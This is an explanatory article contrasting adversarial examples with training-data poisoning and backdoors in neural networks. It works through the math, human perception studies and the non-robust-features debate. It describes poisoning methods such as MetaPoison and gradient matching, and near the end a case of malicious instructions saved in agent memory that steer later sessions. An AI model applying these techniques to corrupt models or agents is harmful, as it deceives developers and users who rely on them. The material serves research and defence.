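# Whether imperceptible input signals can steer what a neural network learns, and how this differs from adversarial examples

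## How a network learns, how it classifies, and what counts as imperceptible

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, with a change too small for people to notice that makes a trained neural network misclassify it. Computer scientists have studied such inputs intensively since 2013. Whether equally small changes to training data can alter what a network learns is a less familiar question. A network affected in this way would later make mistakes on unaltered inputs. Researchers have looked for this effect in image classifiers, image generators, learning agents and language models. Distinguishing it from adversarial examples requires a basic understanding of how data shape a network and what researchers mean when they call a change "imperceptible", which they do not always test.

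### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A neural network is a long calculation. An image classifier starts with the numbers that make up a picture and calculates a probability for each possible label, such as "lion" or "container ship". It does this by multiplying and adding those numbers using adjustable numbers called weights. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined four image classifiers with between 44.5 million and 197.8 million weights in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

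At the start the weights are random, and so are the answers. To train the network, a developer feeds in a picture with a known label and computes the loss, a single number that measures how bad the answer was. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Calculus then yields the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

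θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the picture, y for its label, L for the loss and η for the step size. The developer repeats this step over a large collection of examples, usually in batches, then freezes the weights and puts the network to use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by whether they occur in the training stage (training time) or the deployment stage (test time).

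A training input changes a network's weights, and the change remains after the input is gone, whereas a test input passes through fixed weights and affects only the answer it produces. In a simple network whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w·x, and whose loss is ½(w·x − y)², the gradient with respect to w is (w·x − y)x, a multiple of the picture x. Each training step therefore adds a scaled copy of the picture to the weights, including any faint pattern laid over it. One copy has very little effect, but if the same pattern recurs in thousands of pictures with the same label, the copies can accumulate while the pictures' varied backgrounds partly cancel out. Updates in deep networks are much more complicated, but they also depend on the input.

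### Adversarial examples: the weights stay fixed

Someone who builds an adversarial example leaves θ alone and works on x. The task is to find the perturbation δ, a set of small changes to the pixel values, that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value in the picture, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. Training uses gradients to change the weights so that the loss falls, while the attack uses them to change the picture so that the loss rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a one-step method, δ = ε sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)), which moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A perturbation of this kind changed a network's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon". An attacker who wants a particular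 wrong label t can instead minimise the loss for t within the same limit, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute the effect of such small changes to networks behaving almost linearly, and the weighted sum above shows why that would matter. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the contributions all add up. Under random noise of the same size, most of them cancel. If the weights have equal magnitude, the aimed perturbation shifts the score about 390 times as far as a typical random one.

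Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery of "adversarial examples", and coined the name, a year before that explanation, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network give a chosen label, and found one for every sample they tried. In one set of pictures, they got the classifier AlexNet to label everything an ostrich. On handwritten digits, an average distortion of 0.058 (on a scale where black to white is 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while stronger random noise, at 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. NIST notes that Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method the same year, and that researchers had already fooled simple spam filters in 2004.

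The 2013 work also found, surprisingly, that perturbations designed on one network caused errors in others, including networks trained on separate data. In one comparison of digit classifiers, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1% across pairs. This transfer matters because attackers often cannot see inside their target. In a white-box attack, they have the network's weights and can compute the gradient directly. Attackers without the weights, in what is called a black-box attack, commonly train a surrogate model, design the perturbation on it, and hope that it also works on the target. People who tamper with training data usually face the black-box case, because the network they want to affect does not exist yet.

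Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to adversarial examples. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, attacked a standard classifier of small pictures that had 91.67% accuracy on clean pictures. Its accuracy fell to 39.15% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to one brightness level out of 255, and to zero at eight levels. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training pictures to raise the loss and trains the network to label them correctly. A network of the same design trained this way kept 28.40% accuracy at eight levels, but its accuracy on clean pictures was only 74.39%.

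The four classifiers in the 2026 comparison by Reznik and colleagues were made by the same method but are much stronger. On ImageNet, a harder collection with 1,000 labels, they keep between 42.2% and 62.3% accuracy at four levels. They still do not categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images designed to separate it from another model, each network matched people's choices about half the time, which is no better than chance, while the majority view of other participants predicted those choices at least 85% of the time. The test was deliberately harsh on these four networks. Seventeen other robust networks, which had played no part in making the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

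### What "imperceptible" means

In most of this research, "imperceptible" means that the perturbation stays within the budget ε. A digital picture stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 could become anything from 120 to 136. The budget doesn't limit how many numbers change, so a perturbation normally covers the whole picture.

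This is a convention for measuring change, adopted without much evidence about human eyesight. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured perturbations by pixel distances of this general kind. A fifth of the 27 assumed, without offering evidence, that these distances match human perception well, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no justification.

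Sen and colleagues then ran their own test, in which participants gradually strengthened a perturbation until they could just notice a difference in the picture. Forty-two people passed the attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, the median threshold was 35 levels for a change inside a small rectangle and 12 levels for a change inside a larger one, so no single ε could separate visible changes from invisible ones. The threshold also depended on position, falling from 62 levels when the perturbation altered 288 red values scattered at random to 37 when it altered 288 red values around the cat's eyes. No standard pixel distance can explain this difference, because all of them treat the two changes as equal. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could flick back to the original, which a real viewer often cannot do.

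Tests of whether people notice changes at the usual budgets disagree. Redgrave and Czajka showed bird photographs to 330 people and asked whether each was perturbed. Participants mostly missed the smallest changes, spotted a majority at 4/255, and succeeded over 80% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that take both pictures and text, participants picked out only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. A test with face photographs in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) falls in between. Viewers did no better than chance at 4/255, but were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

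Part of the spread probably comes from the method. Redgrave and Czajka first showed their participants what a perturbed image looks like, then showed them the same photograph at several perturbation strengths. The attacks also leave different kinds of pattern. So 8/255 is better described as "easy to overlook" than as "invisible". "Invisible" fits a budget of 1/255 better, and that budget is still enough for an attack. On the same collection of bird photographs, Redgrave and Czajka reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 73.72% to 0.15% with changes of a single level.

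"Imperceptible" has other meanings outside images. For sound, it means that a listener notices nothing wrong. NIST cites an attack that produces a recording very similar to an existing one, but that a speech-to-text system transcribes as whatever the attacker chose. Text can't be changed by similarly small amounts, because words are discrete. A reader can see every character, so "imperceptible" here means that the reader can't see the connection between the text and its effect on a model. A signal can also be imperceptible statistically, when a slight regularity, such as a shift in how often certain words or digits occur, runs through a large set of examples without making any one of them look odd.

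### Whether perturbations affect people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether people respond to these perturbations as networks do. If so, people and machines would differ less than the usual account suggests. They designed perturbations using ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitates the blur of the human eye. They then showed 38 people the pictures, each for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. As a control, some pictures carried the same perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps its strength but breaks its fit with the image.

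People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants did worse than on clean pictures, and 22 of 35 did worse than on the flipped control, according to the longer version of the paper. In another condition, neither label was correct (for instance, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog"), and people chose the targeted label more often than chance. However, Elsayed and colleagues chose a perturbation budget large enough to notice: 32 levels, or 40 when neither label was correct. They also point out that the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it to be imperceptible. With unlimited time, people generally still named the original object.

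In a later study from Google and Google DeepMind, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used smaller budgets and removed the time pressure. Participants could view two nearly identical versions of one picture for as long as they liked. In the most informative of the three main experiments, one version of an omelette picture might push a network's label towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose which looked more like a cat. Each experiment had about 390 participants and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, and the effect was reliable even at 2 levels.

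At 2 levels, the effect on people was tiny. In the omelette type of experiment, participants sided with the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, while a network that had played no part in designing the perturbations did so on 85.3%. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They had not mistaken an omelette for a cat. Participants also made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single perturbed pictures, even at 16 levels.

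Psychologists disagree about how much such agreement means. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give, although many of their images were visibly strange patterns. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that much of this agreement reflects educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell to near chance. The DeepMind effect is real but very small, and the study's use of matched pairs makes it harder to explain away on these grounds.

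### What would count as a yes

All of these experiments measure how a visual system that has already learned responds to an altered image. Testing whether perturbations affect learning requires adding them to the training examples, then testing on unmodified ones. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) did this with people. Novices learned to recognise moth species, skin lesions and tissue samples from images in which a network had strengthened the features of the correct category, with the changes becoming weaker as training progressed. On unmodified test images, the novices' margin above chance was 33–72% larger than a control group's. The changes were subtle but visible (one moth's wing spots grew larger), and the network also ordered the images from easy to hard, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the perturbations alone.

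For a neural network, the question is similarly whether changes to its training inputs that people would overlook can alter what it does afterwards. The answer is yes only if the perturbed inputs change the weights and this changes the network's behaviour on unaltered inputs. Changed weights alone are weak evidence, because almost any edit to the training data changes them somewhat, as does shuffling the order of the examples. The network therefore has to be compared with one trained in the same way on clean data. A wrong answer to a perturbed picture does not count if the network's weights stayed fixed. Backdoors are hard to place because tampered training data change what the network learns, but it misbehaves only on inputs altered to contain a chosen signal.

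## The same small change at test time and at training time

When an attacker perturbs training images, the weights they are targeting depend partly on those perturbations. Choosing the perturbations is therefore an optimisation problem that contains a second one, training the network.

### The two-level problem

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the training pictures and their labels, δᵢ the perturbation added to picture i, and δ the whole set of perturbations. The attacker's problem is:

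minimise A(θ*(δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every i

where θ*(δ) is the set of weights θ that minimises the training loss Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

A is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained network behaves as the attacker wants. The developer solves the inner problem by training the network, without knowing about the outer one. The labels stay correct, and δᵢ is zero for any picture the attacker does not control.

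The choice of A depends on the attacker's aim. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) tries to make a network label one particular picture of a bird "dog", and its A measures how far the trained network is from doing so. An attacker who wants the network to fail in general can use the negative of its average loss on clean pictures. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) in effect sets up the problem this way. In both cases the attacker does not alter the pictures that the network later gets wrong. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key difference from adversarial examples, since the attacker can affect how the network labels the target picture only through the training set.

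### Why fixed weights are easier to attack

When the weights are fixed, the attacker needs to know how the loss changes with each pixel, and a single run of the standard gradient calculation supplies the answer. For training data, the chain rule gives

dA/dδ = ∇θA · dθ*/dδ

The last factor describes how the final weights would change if a training pixel changed slightly. Those weights result from thousands of gradient steps, each starting where the previous one ended.

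If the training loss were a simple bowl with one lowest point, a formula would give this factor exactly, but using it would involve inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. For a classifier with 44.5 million weights, the smallest of the four that Reznik and colleagues examined, that matrix would have about two quadrillion entries. The alternative is to trace the gradient back through every training step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) notes that the naive version would need terabytes of storage even for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The paper's method stores a few snapshots of training and recomputes the rest, which makes exact gradients possible for models with billions of weights.

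Exact gradients were often infinite on ordinary training procedures and generally no help, because the final result does not vary smoothly with the data. Engstrom and colleagues first had to change the procedure, for instance by replacing some layers and shrinking the network's output tenfold. They could then reduce accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 training pictures, while the best earlier method had reduced it by less than one percentage point. The same altered pictures reduced the accuracy of a standard procedure from 92.8% to 82.6%. These changes were visible, since a pixel could take any valid value. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by 8/255 would have had far less room.

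A real attacker also doesn't know the network's random starting weights or the order in which it will see the pictures. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations designed on a single surrogate model fitted that model at that moment in its training, and did not steer newly initialised networks. Their method settles for an approximation. It takes a surrogate with weights θ₀, runs two training steps on data that include the perturbed pictures, and then adjusts the perturbations to lower A at the point the weights have reached:

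θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇θ L(θ₀, δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η ∇θ L(θ₁, δ)

δ ← δ − β ∇δ A(θ₂)

Here L is the training loss and β is the step size for the perturbations. The method averages each adjustment over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, then clips the perturbations to keep them within the budget. When a surrogate finishes training, the method restarts it with new random weights.

Huang and colleagues look only two training steps ahead, although full training takes around 100,000. They argue that this helps, since numerical errors grow over a longer chain of steps and an exact solution for one training run would fit only that run. Even so, each perturbed picture required 5,760 forward and backward passes through a network, while the one-step attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* needs one.

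Approximations of this kind have since scaled to larger problems. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used another, gradient matching, to plant errors in modern networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. More faithful solvers are still mostly used on small problems. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) tested its method on handwritten digits and on a three-layer network for small colour pictures.

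### A worked example

A linear classifier is simple enough to solve both problems exactly. Take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the format of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes that many of these experiments use. Suppose there are just two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and that every number carries independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. One genuine feature separates the classes. It lies along a direction v of length 1, spread evenly over the picture, so that each entry of v is +1/√3072 or −1/√3072. Measured from the average picture, a clean picture is

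x = 0.25 y v + noise

With clean training data, the best linear weights point along the difference between the two class averages, which is v, because the noise is equally strong in every direction. The score v·x has a mean of 0.25 for one class and −0.25 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each mean is one standard deviation from the dividing line at zero, so a normally distributed score falls on the correct side 84% of the time.

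**Perturbed training.** The attacker picks a fixed pattern u made of +1s and −1s. It is orthogonal to v, meaning that the two agree in sign at exactly half of the positions, so u carries no information about the genuine feature. The attacker adds εu to every training picture of one class and subtracts it from every picture of the other, with ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031. This is an eighth of the noise at any single pixel. Along the pattern's own direction, û = u/√3072, the small changes add up:

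ε√3072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74

That is about 7 standard deviations of the noise. The class averages are now ±(0.25v + 1.74û), and the best linear weights have moved with them:

w = 0.25v + 1.74û

This classifier makes almost no mistakes on the perturbed training pictures. A clean picture lacks the pattern, so only the v part of w contributes to the mean score, which is 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. The noise affects the score through all of w, which has length √(0.25² + 1.74²) ≈ 1.76, so the score's standard deviation is 0.25 × 1.76 ≈ 0.44. The mean is only 0.14 standard deviations from zero, and accuracy is about 56%. The classifier still uses the genuine feature, but it gives seven times as much weight to a direction that contains only noise in clean pictures.

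An attacker can instead apply the same perturbation budget to a test picture, leaving the clean-trained classifier unchanged. The best choice is δ = −ε y sign(v), which moves every pixel against the genuine feature. Together, the 3,072 changes move the score by 1.74 towards the wrong class. The mean score goes from 0.25 on the correct side to 1.49 on the wrong side, about six standard deviations past zero. The classifier then gets roughly one altered picture in a billion right, though it still gets 84% of unaltered pictures right.

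*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a real counterpart to this last step, in which an attack raised a linear classifier's error rate at telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, about eight times 8/255.

If the attacker instead adds that test-time perturbation to the training set, every training picture carries −ε y sign(v) with its correct label. The class averages along v change places, and the best linear weights become −v. On clean pictures, this classifier is wrong wherever the clean-trained one was right, so its accuracy is 16%, much worse than guessing or the 56% reached with the unrelated pattern u.

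Tao and colleagues proved something close to this for a related model with one strong feature and many weak ones. There, perturbations that make the weak features point to the wrong class always do more damage than perturbations that exaggerate them. Deep networks can behave the same way. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on adversarial examples that kept their original labels. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 94.69% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

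### What the linear example leaves out

A linear classifier learns only one direction, so the more it relies on u, the less it relies on v. A deep network could in principle learn both, but small changes to its training data often still mislead it. Yu and colleagues added synthetic patterns that were unrelated to the pictures but that a linear classifier could sort by label, and the same network's accuracy fell to 13.54%. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) designed perturbations at 8/255 using only a linear surrogate, and reduced a deep network's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%.

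The example assumes that each pixel of u lands in the same place every time, but developers routinely crop and flip training pictures at random. When Yu and colleagues used patterns in which neighbouring pixels were unrelated, random cropping and flipping were enough to keep test accuracy high. The patterns worked only after the researchers enlarged each value into a small patch, so that a slight shift left most of the pattern in place.

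It also lets the attacker perturb every picture. When only half are perturbed, a linear classifier fitted by least squares still classifies 83% of clean pictures correctly, because the genuine feature reliably predicts the label and the pattern no longer does. Liu and colleagues found much the same in deep networks, where accuracy dropped sharply only when more than 80% of the pictures were perturbed.

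Finally, the linear problem has one best answer, whatever the starting weights, but a deep network can fit the same data in different ways. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, perturbed a picture so that a network's later layers represented it almost exactly like a target picture from another class. When the developer retrained only the last layer, the boundary between the classes rotated by 23 degrees on average to put the perturbed picture in its labelled class, which put the target in that class too. When all the layers could change, the boundary hardly moved. The early layers changed instead, so that the network again represented the perturbed picture like others of its own class.

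### The two attacks side by side

| | Adversarial example (test time) | Poisoned training data (training time) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker optimises | The perturbation of an input, against fixed weights | The perturbations of training inputs, judged by the network that results from training on them |
| When the attacker needs access | When the network is in use, to the input itself | Before or during training, to some of the data; none later |
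| Which inputs fail | The altered ones | Unaltered ones: a single target, one class or nearly all |
| Whether the effect outlasts the signal | No; the next clean input gets its usual answer | Yes, until further training removes it |
| Dependence on the developer's training recipe | Indirect, through the finished weights, which the attacker may be able to inspect or query | Direct; the attacker has to guess the starting weights, network design and procedure |
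| How people notice the error | A wrong answer to an input that they can still examine | Low accuracy on clean test data if the damage is general; often nothing until the target appears |

The dependence on the training recipe has misled researchers as well as attackers. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced two well-known attacks under conditions like those of the original papers, and the attacks succeeded 92% and 88% of the time. When the researchers switched to the most common training algorithm and added random crops and flips, success fell to 51% and 19%. Some of the supposedly clean pictures were also visibly distorted, and every attack they tested weakened at a budget of 8/255.

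The perturbations of Huang and colleagues held up better, keeping most of their effect under such changes. Xu and colleagues show that success also depends on the choice of target, even when the attacker knows the recipe. In 900 attacks that perturbed 1% of the training set, the average success rate was 78.94%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

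Test data can hide a general failure if it contains the same pattern as the training data. In the worked example, a developer who sets aside some of the perturbed pictures for testing will measure almost perfect accuracy. The developer will measure the 56% only on pictures from another source. A targeted attack is even harder to notice, because the network's accuracy stays normal on everything but the target.

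### Backdoors need a signal at both stages

A backdoor combines the two columns of the table, since the attacker has to alter both the training data and, later, the input.

The linear classifier trained on half-perturbed data already has this weakness. It scores 83% on clean pictures, close enough to 84% that the gap is unlikely to raise concern. If the attacker adds the pattern that marked the opposite class in training, again at 8/255, accuracy falls to about 21%. The same pattern has no effect on a classifier trained on clean data, which gives u no weight, so the weakness comes from the training data. This differs from ordinary poisoning because the attacker must also alter the inputs at test time, and accuracy on clean inputs stays high.

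### Changed weights and changed context

Language models raise a harder case because they can learn a task from their context. A model's context is the text it processes when it produces an answer, including any instructions, documents and earlier conversation. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) defines in-context learning as learning new tasks from examples in the input without updating the model's weights.

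Training changes a model's stored weights and context does not, but their effects on the output can be mathematically equivalent. *Learning without training* (2025) analyses a simplified block of a transformer, the design behind most language models, and shows that a context affects its output exactly as a particular change to one layer's weights would. Innocenti and Achour extend the result to more positions in the text and to later blocks, and check it on simple regression tasks. The equivalence applies only to the output for a given context, and a new conversation without that context starts from the same stored weights as before.

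A test-time attack can also have lasting effects, so persistence does not distinguish it from a training-time attack either. Many AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, save notes for later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested two of them and found that a malicious instruction saved in one session could influence a later one without any further action by the attacker. Hermes, which loaded its saved notes automatically at the start of every session, was much more vulnerable than OpenClaw, which looked up its notes only when it called a search tool. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) notes that such an effect lasts as long as the memory does. That could be longer than a set of weights stays in use.

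A better criterion is what it takes to undo the effect. Deleting a malicious note removes its influence from every later session that starts without it, whereas deleting a poisoned picture after training does not change the model, because the picture has already affected the weights. Material in a context or a memory file therefore belongs with test-time attacks, however long it stays there. This partly matches the standard classification, NIST's taxonomy. According to the OECD, an international policy organisation, the taxonomy lists poisoning and adds a separate category for generative AI called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will process.

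Under this criterion, some attacks made at test time also count as attacks on training. In test-time adaptation, a deployed network keeps adjusting its weights to the inputs it receives. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes an attack on such systems that has the same two-level form as data poisoning. The attacker slips altered inputs into a batch, the network adapts to the whole batch, and it then misclassifies other people's unaltered inputs in that batch. Solving this exactly is again too difficult, so a common shortcut treats the current weights as fixed, which turns the problem back into an ordinary search for adversarial perturbations. The attack still differs from an adversarial example because the weights do change and the misclassified inputs are unaltered.

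## Patterns people cannot see that networks already learn from

In the linear example, an attacker had to invent a pattern and add it to the training pictures. Ordinary collections of pictures already contain faint patterns that predict the label, and networks learn them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this is a main reason adversarial examples exist. On their account, an attack often works by reversing patterns that help a network classify normal pictures.

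### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over all pictures and their labels. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation allowed for each picture:

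E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. A feature that passes the first test but fails the second is useful and non-robust. It helps with normal pictures, but an attacker can reverse it using a perturbation in Δ.

The genuine feature in the linear example is predictive but not robust. After rescaling, its average agreement with the label is 0.71, and an attack at 8/255 reduces it to −4.2. A feature would be robust only if its class averages were too far apart for an attack of that size to close the gap.

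Ordinary training teaches a network both robust and non-robust features, because any useful feature lowers the loss. Adversarial training measures the loss after the worst perturbation, which makes non-robust features point to the wrong class, so relying on them raises the loss.

### The relabelling experiment

To test whether non-robust features are enough to learn from, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nothing else was useful:

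1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels.
2. For every training picture, they chose a target class. In one version the choice was random. In the other it was always the next class on the list, so that every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer".
3. They perturbed each picture in 100 small steps until the standard network assigned it to the target class.
4. They replaced the correct label with the target class.
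5. They trained a new network from random weights on these pictures alone, then tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

The budget limited the length of the perturbation, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared changes, to 0.5 on a scale where each number in a picture runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 numbers, that is a change of about 2.3 brightness levels each. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, though Ilyas and colleagues support this claim with sample pictures rather than a test of viewers.

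They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The new networks labelled normal test pictures correctly at these rates:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |
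| Guessing | 10% | about 11% |

Fixed relabelling is the harsher test, because a network that learned only from the visible content would call every bird a cat and get almost no normal pictures right. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and the shifted label for only 16.2%, so the faint pattern had affected its learning more than the visible content had.

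This is evidence about learning because the perturbations existed only in the training set, and the test pictures were unaltered.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which an adversarially trained network guided the perturbations. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so perturbations designed using it should contain little that another network can learn. With fixed relabelling, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of normal pictures and the shifted one for 65.5%, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test pictures, networks trained on the original perturbations still reached 55% accuracy with random relabelling and 44% with fixed.

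A discussion published in the online journal Distill in August 2019 raised two rival explanations. One is that the new network merely recovers the old one from its answers, a process known as distillation. Ilyas and colleagues, in their reply to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, note that the experiment works even when the two networks have different designs, so the new one cannot be reproducing the old one's weights. It could be reproducing the old one's features, but that is what they set out to show.

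The other explanation is a stronger objection to the random relabelling result. A perturbation pushes every feature slightly towards the target class, including the robust ones. When the labels are random, those pushes weakly correlate robust features with the label, and a network could learn from that correlation instead. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier restricted to ten robust features. With random relabelling it reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 pictures, which is a lower bound on the leakage from robust features. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With fixed relabelling the classifier reached 6.81%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result from fixed relabelling is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3% from random relabelling.

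### How a perturbation can teach a class

The linear example shows why wrong labels need not mislead the new network. Measured from the average picture, pictures of class +1 lie on average at 0.25 along the direction v, and pictures of class −1 at −0.25. A perturbation of length 0.5 moves an average +1 picture to −0.25, and the experimenter relabels it −1, so its position along v matches its label again. A new classifier trained on such pictures learns the correct relationship between v and the classes, even though every label looks wrong to a person.

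If the class averages had been +2 and −2, the same perturbation would have left the picture's feature value at 1.5. Its new label would contradict the feature, and the new classifier would learn to swap the two classes. This is roughly what happened in the control with the adversarially trained network.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version of this for simple neural networks. They train one network on N correctly labelled pictures and then perturb a picture xₙ by a single gradient step. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation rₙ points along the same line as

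(T/N) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + ξₙ

T is the training time, and Φ is a positive number that depends on how often the two pictures activate the same units in the network. The sum runs over the whole training set, adding the pictures of one class and subtracting those of the other. It can grow with training time and with the number of pixels, while the remainder ξₙ stays small. As in a linear network, copies of the training pictures accumulate in the weights, and the gradient with respect to a new picture is computed from those weights. A perturbation that looks like noise can therefore contain a blend of every picture the network learned from.

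The next step is to train a second network on the perturbations, either alone or added to mislabelled images. Kumano and colleagues prove that the second network will very probably classify an input as the first does if the input lies far enough from each network's approximate decision boundary and both approximations place it in the same class.

With random labels, one part of the required distance for the second network shrinks as the perturbation grows, and another shrinks as the number of examples grows. In the linear case, the visible contents of N randomly labelled pictures largely cancel, so their sum grows only in proportion to √N. The perturbations all carry the same pattern, matched to the label, so their sum grows in proportion to N. With enough examples, the pattern outweighs the visible contents even if it is faint in every picture.

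The proof holds for any distribution of data. An earlier paper, *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, required all the training samples to be at right angles to each other, though it also covered perturbations that change only a few pixels. The later proof instead assumes that the layer is wider than the square of the number of inputs, multiplied by further factors. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the square alone is over nine million. In experiments on artificial data, about 100 units were enough.

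The mathematics also assumes that the weights hardly move during training, which keeps the network almost linear, and it covers only two-layer networks with two classes. It explains how a network can learn from perturbations, but it doesn't predict the 63.3% or 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured in deep networks.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples carry no lesson at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, took a target network f and ten others of the same design, each trained from different random weights. He then looked for perturbations that minimise

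L(f, x + δ, t) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

The first term pushes the target network towards the wrong class t. The second term keeps the other ten networks on the correct class y, which removes anything the networks share.

At 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as a standard attack. They fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The new network gave the correct label for 2.5% of normal pictures and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned only from what people can see.

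His results with the standard attack also differ from those of Ilyas and colleagues. At 8/255, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of normal pictures and the shifted label for 40.4%, so the visible content influenced it more than the faint pattern did. When he instead limited the length of the perturbation, as they had, but set the limit five times higher, the network gave the correct label for 33.2% and the shifted label for 27.3%, so the faint pattern had slightly more influence. Networks can clearly learn from non-robust features even when the visible ones are misleading. Which kind influences them more seems to depend on the attack, the limit on the perturbation and the network's design.

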